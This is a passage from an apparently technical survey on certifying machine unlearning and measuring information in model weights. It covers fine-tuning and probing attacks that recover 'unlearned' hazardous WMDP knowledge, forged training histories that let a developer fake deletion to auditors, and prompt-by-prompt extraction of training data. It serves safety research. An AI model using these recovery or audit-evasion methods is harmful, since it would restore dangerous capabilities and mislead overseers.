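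They also argue that the guarantee is stronger than it needs to be. It hides the difference between any two starting points within the length limit C₀, and one of those could be an untrained network. Suppose the procedure, starting from the trained model, sometimes fails to reach a target accuracy. Then

P(failure from an untrained start) ≤ e^ε × P(failure from the trained model) + 2δ

If noisy fine-tuning fails 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model, and ε = 1, it fails at most about 14% of the time when it starts from an untrained network. So if it reliably produced a good model from the trained one in fewer steps than retraining, it would usually do so from an untrained network too. It would then be a faster way to retrain, and the retraining method in the original comparison would have been unnecessarily slow.

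Dolgova and Stich do not present this as a strict impossibility result. An 86% chance of success might take far fewer training steps than a 95% chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The argument also applies only to procedures that fix the number of steps in advance, whatever the starting weights.

In the CIFAR-10 run with 11 noisy steps, for example, halving the weights 11 times reduced the original model's contribution to a vector of length at most 0.01, while the noise left at the end had length about 42. Fine-tuning therefore started from an almost random network, and its lead over retraining probably owed little to what the original model had learned.

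The definition compares only the model trained on all the data with the one trained on the retained data, so a certificate does not need to cover every starting point. These two models may be close together, so Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between them. They train ten pairs of models, giving both models in a pair the same initial weights, data order and settings, but showing one of them retained records in place of the forgotten ones. They measure how far apart each pair ends up and use a cautious value, such as a high quantile, as the estimate. They also divide the weight space into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step.

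With both changes, the procedure removed a whole CIFAR-10 class and kept 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining. It took less than a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes. That time can't include estimating the distance, which requires many full training runs. The estimate is worth making only if a developer can reuse it for many similar requests, and Dolgova and Stich advise repeating it if the kind of deletion changes substantially.

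The resulting certificate is conditional on the estimate being high enough. Even if the developer uses the largest of the ten measured distances, an eleventh pair has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. For an unconditional guarantee, the developer must add the chance of exceeding the limit to δ. Supporting a δ of 10⁻⁵ from measurements alone would therefore take around 100,000 pairs. Proofs could replace the measurements, but Dolgova and Stich find usable results only in certain cases, such as convex losses and some shallow networks. If the estimate later proves too low, the developer can recalculate ε for the same model without repeating the unlearning, but by then an attacker may already have the weights.

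### Biased requests and rounding errors

An estimated distance can also fail when deletion requests aren't random. Guo and Cao argue that existing Newton-step certificates assume the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Real requests tend to cluster, for example when many users in one country exercise a new privacy right. Removing a cluster changes the mix of the data and moves the retrained model further from the original, so the Newton step becomes less accurate and the certified distance grows. The required noise is proportional to that distance, so the model loses more accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-10, an existing method lost more accuracy the further the deletions moved the retained data from the original mix. The dangerous documents a developer wants to remove would be very far from a random sample.

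Their remedy is to take several short Newton steps, each within a region where a quadratic approximation is accurate. The proof then needs only the maximum curvature within those regions. In practice, they suggest estimating this maximum from a few calculations. If the estimate is too low, the certificate again understates the distance.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the file that a developer releases, because the proof uses exact numbers and computers round. In the common 16-bit format, for example, subtracting 1 from 4,096 gives 4,096 again, so a deletion of that size would have no effect. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that process one deletion request after another. Such a system keeps running totals, subtracts each deleted record from them, and solves an equation to get the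 new weights. Rounding errors build up in the totals, so the weights can solve the stored equation perfectly and still be too far from those that retraining would produce.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, checking only the stored equation led to false approvals. They instead track the largest rounding error that could have accumulated and use it to bound the distance to exact retraining. A developer releases a model only if this bound is within the limit. The method worked with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it certified only a small linear layer on top, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The loss is convex for that layer, so the retrained weights are uniquely defined. The method does not remove anything that the fixed part learned about the forgotten records.

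### Forged training histories

An outsider can't verify unlearning by checking whether the released weights could have come from training without the forget set, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Ordinary training computes an average gradient for each batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, in a model that estimates an average, the batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} produce exactly the same update. If someone asks the developer to remove the 5, the developer can leave the model unchanged and claim that it was trained on the second batch.

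Thudi and colleagues turn this into a method for forging a whole training history. A developer finds every batch in the training log that contained the forgotten record and, for each one, samples replacement batches until one gives almost the same update. An auditor can rerun each logged step and check that it leads to the next saved weights, but the check has to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues found forged batches for standard models and datasets, so an unchanged model can come with a plausible record of training without the forgotten data.

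They conclude that this invalidates existing approximate unlearning methods insofar as those methods rely on the final weights as evidence. The objection defeats a definition that requires only that the weights be reachable without the forget set. It does not refute (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares how likely two procedures are to produce each set of weights. Leaving the model unchanged generally fails that test, even if retraining could in principle reach the same weights with extremely low probability. The forged history also depends on the forgotten record, since the developer chose each replacement batch to imitate one that contained it. Golatkar and colleagues' rule that the reference must not use the forget set therefore excludes the forged history.

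But nobody can see these probabilities in a single released model. As with differential privacy, the certificate applies to the procedure, so an auditor has to verify what computation the developer ran, including whether the noise was random and whether anyone picked a convenient draw. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer supplies a proof that a particular program ran on particular data. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a proof would not account for rounding, so the auditor would also need to check the effect of rounding. An outside tester who has only the weights can try to extract the forgotten data, but can't confirm that every such attempt must fail.

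## Facts and skills that have no reference distribution

Unlearning certificates cover knowledge that came from identifiable records, because a developer can define what it means to train without those records. Much dangerous knowledge can't be traced to specific records. Mutual information measures how much the weights W vary with a secret Y, so the secret must be able to vary. But a developer releases one model, trained in one world where each question has one true answer. If Y has only one possible value, its entropy is zero, and since mutual information can't exceed entropy, I(Y; W) is zero whatever the weights contain.

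*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* raises the same problem for the information in a book. Shannon's theory treats the book as one draw from a distribution over possible books, and it is doubtful that such a distribution exists. Applying the theory to a fact requires specifying what else could have been true, and with what probabilities. This is easy for some kinds of knowledge but makes no sense for others.

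### Four test cases

The first case is an arbitrary date. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, 1948. We can imagine a world where it was founded in 1949 and every document gives that year. If the two years are equally likely, weights that always produce the right year carry one bit about Y, the founding year. The imagined rewriting must also change documents that reveal the year indirectly, such as an article about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998.

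Other facts follow from facts that the model is supposed to keep. The WHO's constitution came into force on 7 April 1948, a Wednesday. Anyone who knows the date and the rules of the calendar can work out the weekday, so the weights can't add any information about it. A model retrained without any document that mentions the weekday could still answer correctly. Private facts can leak in the same way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model retrained without one person's records. When a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people.

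A mathematical result is an even harder case. A distant digit of pi is the same in every training run and in every world anyone can coherently describe, so its entropy is zero and the weights carry zero information about it. Yet a capable model can compute it. The data processing inequality still holds, but it no longer limits the attacker's success, because the bounds on guessing compare an attacker with the best blind guess, which is always right when a quantity has only one possible value.

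We could instead describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done the calculation. For that person the ten digits are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. But this violates another premise of the theorem, that the output depends on the secret only through the weights and the side information. A program that computes pi always gets the digit right without receiving any information about it from either source, so under this prior ordinary arithmetic appears to create information.

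The last case is a skill, which may involve no hidden answer. WMDP, a benchmark on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, includes questions about which arguments make a given function return a particular number. The function in the question determines the answer, so given the question, the weights carry zero information about the answer, whether the model solves every such problem or none. Letting Y be whether the model can solve these problems doesn't help either, because Y has zero entropy both when training always produces a capable model and when it always produces an incapable one.

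### Swapping the answer

Deeb and Roger turn the first case into a definition. If the true answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. They may still vary with the random choices made in training. With Y as the answer and W_u as the unlearned weights, removal is complete if and only if

I(Y; W_u) = 0

Deeb and Roger apply this definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949. The definition therefore covers the arbitrary date but not the other three cases.

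Nobody can check the definition directly for a large model, because that would mean rewriting the training data and repeating pretraining many times. Deeb and Roger test one of its consequences instead:

1. Collect independent facts that the model knows, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
2. Split the facts at random into an accessible part T and a held-out part V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
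4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Because the facts are independent, good answers on V must come from the original weights, as with the 1,000 random facts discussed earlier. Training on T can only undo a general tendency to withhold such facts.

They ran this test mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's activations on harmful text and is designed to preserve them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on statements of wrong answers. For each method, they limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%.

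Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions with four options. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Contents | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | At least 88% |
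| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions, filtered to reduce overlap | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people, taught by fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

The need to protect other abilities does not explain the high recovery rates. Fine-tuning still brought back much of the knowledge of dates after Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

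Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information in a model's weights. Suppose a model is expected to get 70% of the held-out questions right and the four options are equally likely to be correct. Its answers then carry at least 0.64 bits per question, or about 100 bits over 157 questions, so the weights must hold at least that much.

This conclusion depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could check this for the invented birthdays, where a model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above chance. Real facts can be related to one another. For example, the Years dataset includes the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. A model that retains the facts that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him can deduce the answer. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from knowledge that nobody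 tried to remove, although this is unlikely to explain recovery rates near 90% on three quite different datasets.

A failed attack proves much less, since it may have missed information that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts would not help with the rest. To test their attack on a difficult case, they first taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other invented people. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack restored it to 83%.

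The low recovery rates in the table are therefore hard to interpret. Guessing among four options gives a rate of at least 25%, so a rate under 35% is little evidence that the birthdays are still in the weights. The two methods may have removed them, but Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn against judging unlearning methods on facts taught that way. The result was also fragile, because the attack did recover the information in an earlier version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different birthdays.

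Later work supports the same conclusion. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data brought back hazardous knowledge, which such data can't have taught. Zhang and colleagues compared unlearning methods with a retrained network in image experiments, and only fine-tuning on retained data held up about as well as retraining. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy small changes to the weights can restore after certified unlearning. Both this limit and the certificate require a retrained model as the reference, which is easy to define for a class of labelled images but not for a skill.

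### Choosing a safe model

Research on copyright offers a reference that doesn't require an imagined world. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, choose a "safe" model for each protected work C, trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

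Adding this up over all outputs that closely resemble C shows that the chance of copying on one prompt is at most 2^k times the safe model's chance. If the safe model reproduces a passage by accident with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ and k is 50, the real model reproduces it with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁰.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any protected work, at least one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the smaller probabilities add up to 3/4, rescaling multiplies them by 4/3, so k is about 0.42 bit. A passage that only one model has memorized usually gets almost no probability.

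This works with any training method and needs no added noise, but it limits only the outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that the weights could encode the entire training set without violating the definition. In the construction above, an attacker who has the files can run one of the two models alone. By the data processing inequality, a bound on the weights also applies to the outputs, but not the other way around.

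The bound also applies to one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy it for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user reconstruct the whole training set. The safe model in this proof produces pure coin flips, so it contains no protected work. Suppose prompt number i asks for bit i of the dataset. With k = 0.01, the model may give the correct bit with probability 2^0.01 × 0.5, or about 50.35%. A majority vote over roughly 112,000 replies gives the right bit 99% of the time, and the user can repeat this for each bit. A bound on the information in the weights would cover all the replies together.

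Even a single prompt can be enough to extract a work when k is allowed to vary from prompt to prompt. Cohen imagines a training method that also stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Given that description, the model trained on the work reproduces it with certainty, while the other model gives it a tiny but positive probability. The work is then the only output with positive probability under both models, so its probability after rescaling is 1. This still satisfies the definition, but k is so large on this prompt that the guarantee provides no meaningful protection.

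Cohen proposes a replacement that covers the user's whole interaction with the model. It compares the user's chance of copying a work with what it would have been if training had excluded everything derived from that work. If no two training items derive from the same protected work, differentially private training limits the chance of copying to at most about e^ε × N times this baseline, where N is the number of protected works behind the training data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, this factor is about 30 million, so the bound is useful only if the user is very unlikely to copy anything by accident.

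A developer could apply the same idea to a dangerous skill by choosing an older, harmless model as the safe one. But k would then have to cover every improvement since that model, including the useful ones. If the new model can exceed the old one's probabilities by 0.1 bit per token, the difference can reach 100 bits over a 1,000-token answer, and the bound allows a dangerous answer to become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. A more capable safe model would reduce k but might have the dangerous skill itself. Cohen's replacement doesn't remove the difficulty, because it needs a record of what derives from what. Such a record is at least conceivable for a novel, which has an author and a first edition, but nobody can list everything that derives from the skill of finding software flaws.

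### Information without probabilities

Algorithmic information theory avoids the choice of a distribution altogether. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. For a file of random bits it is close to the file's own length, because no program can do much better than to contain the file. The algorithmic mutual information between two files is

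I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two files together. It is defined for one released set of weights and one document, so it doesn't require imagining other worlds or training runs. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi prove in *Algorithmic Statistics* that when the files come from a known computable distribution, the average saving equals ordinary mutual information, up to an error that depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution.

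There is also a counterpart to the data processing inequality, which Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, traces to work from 1974. In the form that Gács and colleagues prove, let w be the released weights, y the secret document and f the attacker's whole procedure. Then

I(f(w) : y) ≤ I(w : y) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the files. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the procedure, including any prompts, documents or fine-tuning data built into it. Without this term the law would be false, because an attacker can ignore the weights and run a program that simply prints the document. For a ten-page document of 30,000 bits, that program is itself about 30,000 bits long. Random choices hardly help the attacker. The probability of gaining d bits by luck is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵈ.

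Levin goes further and proposes that no physically realizable process can increase the information about a specific sequence. If he is right, the law covers every possible elicitation method, algorithmic or not.

For long, irregular secrets, this bound is close to what a developer wants. If the weights share 100 bits with the ten-page document, and the attacker's procedure takes 1,000 bits to describe, the output can share at most about 1,100 bits with the document, plus the constant. The bound doesn't protect short secrets, because the constant depends on the choice of programming language and can easily exceed the 13 bits of a PIN or the single bit that separates 1948 from 1949.

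The bound is also loose because K(f), the term for the attacker's procedure, counts all the information the attacker supplies, relevant or not. A megabyte of incompressible fine-tuning data adds 8 million bits to K(f), so the bound no longer rules out full recovery of the document, even if the data are unrelated to it.

Pi is also a problem for Kolmogorov complexity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that a fixed program can print the first n binary digits of pi given n, and stating n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. For the first trillion digits, that is 52 bits. A file can therefore share only a tiny amount of information with those digits, however much work it takes to compute them. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it can't distinguish a model that can do a long calculation from one that can't.

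Even where the law would be useful, a developer can't establish its premise. No program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a short program shows that a file's complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high. To certify that the weights share little with a document, the developer would have to prove that the two have no short joint description. Suppose the weights contain the document with its bits flipped wherever a distant stretch of pi has a 1. An ordinary compression program couldn't distinguish the result from noise, but a short program could undo the flips. Achille and colleagues set Kolmogorov's measure aside because nobody can calculate it for a modern network.

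### Dangerous skills built from ordinary knowledge

For a skill, the remaining candidate reference is a model retrained without the relevant data, which is what unlearning certificates use. Someone has to decide which data are relevant, and Bogen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be even for a cartoon character. To remove Spiderman from an image model, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him but keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also ruin the model. The narrower deletion can easily fail. CommonCanvas, an image generator, can draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its training data came from personal photographs.

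Dangerous skills are more entangled with other knowledge than characters are. Finding a flaw in a program requires knowing how programs use memory, how they handle unexpected input and how to read unfamiliar code. Ordinary programming courses teach all of this. If a developer deletes only the documents that combine these lessons into an attack, the retrained model may combine them itself. If the developer deletes one of the lessons, the model also becomes worse at writing safe software, since it may fail to avoid a vulnerability it no longer understands. Barez and colleagues describe both problems.

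The same problem arises inside the network with existing unlearning methods. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these methods make models worse at ordinary science because harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. An update meant to remove a harmful ability also changes weights that harmless tasks depend on.

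Neither a certificate nor information theory can determine which data belong in the forget set. If the retained data are enough for a model to learn the skill, the retrained reference model has it too, and even a perfect certificate proves only that the released model is as dangerous as the reference. A wider forget set gives a different reference and a different certificate.

Some dangerous tasks depend on details that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as the location of an unpublished flaw in a particular program or a quantity that took years of experiments to measure. Deeb and Roger's definition applies to these details, and removing them could stop an attacker who has no other way to get them. This protection works only if the task requires those details. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route to a harmful chemical may find another that starts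 from different materials.

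## Probing, and information that is present but hard to use

Even when the information about a secret is well defined, weights can carry all of it in a form that no practical attacker can read. Suppose a developer encrypts a ten-page document of 30,000 bits with a random 256-bit key, stores the result in a model's weights and destroys the key. Anyone with both the weights and the key could recover the document, so someone who has only the weights is uncertain about at most the 256 bits of the key. Therefore

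I(Y; W) ≥ 30,000 − 256 = 29,744 bits

To read the document, an attacker has to find the key. Trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about 10⁵¹ years, and for a good cipher nobody knows a much faster way. Unlimited computation would be enough, though, because almost certainly only one key turns the stored data into readable English. It would not have been enough against the one-time pad, whose key was as long as the secret.

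A limit on the information in the weights is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. A model that exceeds the limit may still be safe in practice, as long as the secret remains too hard to extract.

That kind of safety can lapse when someone finds a better method. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But nobody can recall weights after release, so an attacker can keep a copy and wait for a better method. A true bound on mutual information would still hold against that method.

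### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited set of predictors, V. Each predictor f in V turns an observation x into probabilities for the possible values of Y. It can also predict without an observation, written ∅. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average that any predictor in the set achieves:

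H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of log₂ (1 / f[X](Y)) over all f in V

Usable information is how much the observation lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. If V contains only predictors that run in a reasonable time, the encrypted document provides almost no usable information.

Processing can increase usable information. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let V be the logistic predictors, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and convert it into a probability. Since a and b each average 1/2 whether Y is 0 or 1, no weighted sum of them helps predict Y, so the usable information is zero.

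Now give the predictor a third input, the product ab. For every combination of flips,

Y = a + b − 2ab

so a weighted sum now determines Y, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along, because a and b already determined Y.

Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of the same effect. lydianottingham objects that someone who decrypts a message by trying every key must also know the language to tell the message from gibberish. That knowledge does belong in the side information, but it can't account for the whole gain, because the 30,000 bits measure how uncertain the document remains to a reader who already knows English.

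Mutual information is very hard to estimate for high-dimensional quantities, but Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples when V is simple enough. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. However, usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, which extends a bound on the weights to every elicitation method. A limit on usable information therefore covers only the predictors in V, and an attacker can get around it with a single multiplication.

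### Observers with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's computing time instead of naming a set of predictors. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within time T, they choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The number of bits needed to encode the data with that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

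The difference from ordinary entropy is clearest for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. A million-bit string generated from a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. An encrypted document also looks to such an observer much like noise with nothing to learn.

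Other computations produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules based on their neighbours. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. They quickly learned to do this under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are tiny programs, so they contain little information by either Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure. The same reasoning applies to results that a model can compute for itself, such as digits of pi.

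For a safety guarantee, the observer's available computing time matters most. Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity typically grows with computing time while time-bounded entropy falls, so data that look like noise to one attacker may contain structure that an attacker with more computing time can learn. Epiplexity also counts all structure, whatever it is about, so it can't bound what someone learns about a particular secret.

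### What a probe measures

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's activations. If it can predict a property from them, researchers often conclude that the model has learned that property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow for properties of the input text.

Whether "love" is a noun or a verb depends on the sentence. A language model computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed function, so by the data processing inequality, they can't carry more information about the word's part of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they carry exactly as much, because an unlimited probe could reconstruct the sentence and predict the part of speech from it. A perfect probe therefore measures how well the text determines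 the part of speech. It would get the same result from an untrained network with random weights, provided that network also produces different activations for every sentence.

Real probes can miss information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from the language model BERT with a control that gave each word the same vector in every context. In English, the part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, which the best probe reduced to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with the control. In Turkish, the control did better, leaving 0.23 bits compared with 0.36 for BERT. BERT's activations can't contain less information than the control, since they determine the word and therefore its fixed vector. The probe had too little training data to extract everything. Its score measures how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition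 of ease of extraction. Usable information, with V as the set of allowed probes, is one candidate.

Probing for a secret from the training data is a different matter. The activations h(W, x) depend on both the weights and the prompt. If the prompt x has no connection with the secret Y, then

I(Y; h(W, x)) ≤ I(Y; W)

and any information about Y in the activations must have come from the weights. A probe that names the capital of an invented country, without having seen that answer in its own training, is evidence of stored knowledge. A probe that recognises whether a text is about chemistry may only be reading the text.

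Showing that one layer's activations on one prompt carry no information about a secret doesn't limit how much the weights contain about it, because activations at another layer or on another prompt may still carry some.

### Linear concept erasure

A developer who only needs to defeat a limited class of probes can get an exact guarantee. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) edit activations so that no linear probe can use a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. They prove that linear probes cannot use the concept exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class, here men and women. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the class labels.

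The proof that equal averages are enough is short. It covers any convex loss, which includes the standard ones for training probes:

1. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss of the average prediction for that class.
2. A linear probe's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average activation.
3. If the averages are equal, this prediction is the same for every class.
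4. So the probe does no better than one that ignores the activations and always gives that prediction.

Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. Let m be the overall average activation, and let B be a matrix that rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Let P be the projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept after this rescaling. LEACE replaces each activation vector h with

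h − B⁻¹ P B (h − m)

For a concept with two classes, this removes a single dimension.

The guarantee covers only the loss, so a linear rule can still guess correctly more often than chance. Suppose one class has the value −1 three-quarters of the time and +3 otherwise, while the other has +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from the value. But guessing the class from the sign is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank examples.

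In practice, the edit can leave other information mostly intact. After Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a concept that a model relies on does more damage. When they removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random dimensions made no difference.

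### What survives linear erasure

The two coin flips already satisfy LEACE's condition, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and a probe that can multiply would still recover Y. Neural network layers are also nonlinear, so the rest of the model might recover it too. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without ruining the activations is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

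Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how well nonlinear probes recover race and gender from text representations after each of five earlier erasure methods, not including LEACE. Even after the best of these methods, the strongest probe was 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

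Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence between its representation and the attribute. The measure also detects nonlinear relationships, and in theory it is zero only when the two are independent. Obliviator brought the probes' performance close to chance. The representation lost the least usefulness when the developer had labels for the task it should still support, and it lost less in more capable language models. But Akbari and colleagues estimate the dependence from a finite sample and test only certain probes, so their results are strong experimental evidence but do not guarantee that the attribute has been erased.

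Side information, such as a patient's diagnosis, weakens erasure too. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares a model's representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether each patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In their data, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averaged 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they had a tube. It would then average 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among the others. LEACE makes these two averages equal for every linear score, so no such score can exist after erasure. Any linear score that still detects a collapsed lung must therefore differ, on average, between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis.

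An attacker who knows the diagnosis can exploit that difference, and in the experiments chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing all dependence between the representation and the tube wouldn't solve the problem, because He and colleagues give a counterexample in which the diagnosis acts like the key to a one-time pad.

Their variant of LEACE equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis. With it, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic performance they had lost under LEACE, while leakage of information about tubes stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Like LEACE, it gives an exact guarantee only for linear probes and only on the data used to compute the averages. On new patients, a small difference between the averages remains, and it is larger when the representation has many dimensions and the sample is small.

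Erasure suits the hospital because recipients see only the edited representations. But an attacker with a model's weights can read the activations before the edit or skip the edit. Fine-tuning could also rebuild an ability from activations that contained no trace of it.

### Outputs and hidden states after unlearning

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ask whether unlearning methods remove knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it. At each step of a reply, the model's last layer turns a vector R, the hidden state, into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving R in a direction v raises all scores equally, the reply can't reveal anything stored along v.

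Let ε measure how far a unit step along v departs from raising all scores equally. Let S be the sensitive content of the right answer, let μ be the average position along v for each value of S, and let τ² be the variance of bell-curve noise around that average. Reisizadeh and colleagues derive two bounds, given here for the case where μ also follows a bell curve:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + Var(μ) / τ²) bits

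I(S; next token | text so far) ≤ ε² × Var(μ) nats

With Var(μ) = 100, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 3.3 bits about the answer, while the next token reveals at most 0.014 bit. This upper bound is per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens could reveal up to 14 bits. But if ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however much the hidden state carries. A developer can achieve this by changing only the last layer.

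The theorem doesn't quite fit a real model. It assumes noise that is independent of the text so far, but the paper also defines R as a fixed function of that text, which rules out such noise. Pimentel and colleagues' argument also applies. A hidden state that carries full information about the question also carries full information about the right answer if the question determines it, even if the model never learned that answer. A large I(S; R) therefore doesn't prove that anything survived unlearning. The practical point still holds, because anyone with the weights can replace a last layer that ignores part of the hidden state.

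For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues train a new output layer, or probe, on 80% of the questions in the forget set and test it on the other 20%. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, a model unlearned with a method called NPO answered 2004, but a probe on a late layer gave the correct answer, 2005. On a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models repeated almost none of the forgotten text, while probes on several layers recovered a significant amount. On the biology questions from WMDP, three unlearning methods brought the output score close to zero, but probes still recovered substantial content.

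These results are good evidence of hidden knowledge, but they don't measure how much of it came from the original weights. The probes learn from questions on the same subjects as the test, and they aren't compared with probes on a model retrained without the forget set. That comparison would show how well a probe can do by learning the topic and guessing.

The proposed fix, PARS, includes the probes in unlearning. It trains them to reproduce the forget set from several hidden layers, while changing the model to make them fail and to preserve its performance on retained data. This takes two to three times as long as ordinary unlearning. On the news benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues compare it with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The relearning attack fine-tunes the model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set:

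| Score on the news benchmark | Before unlearning | SAM | PARS |
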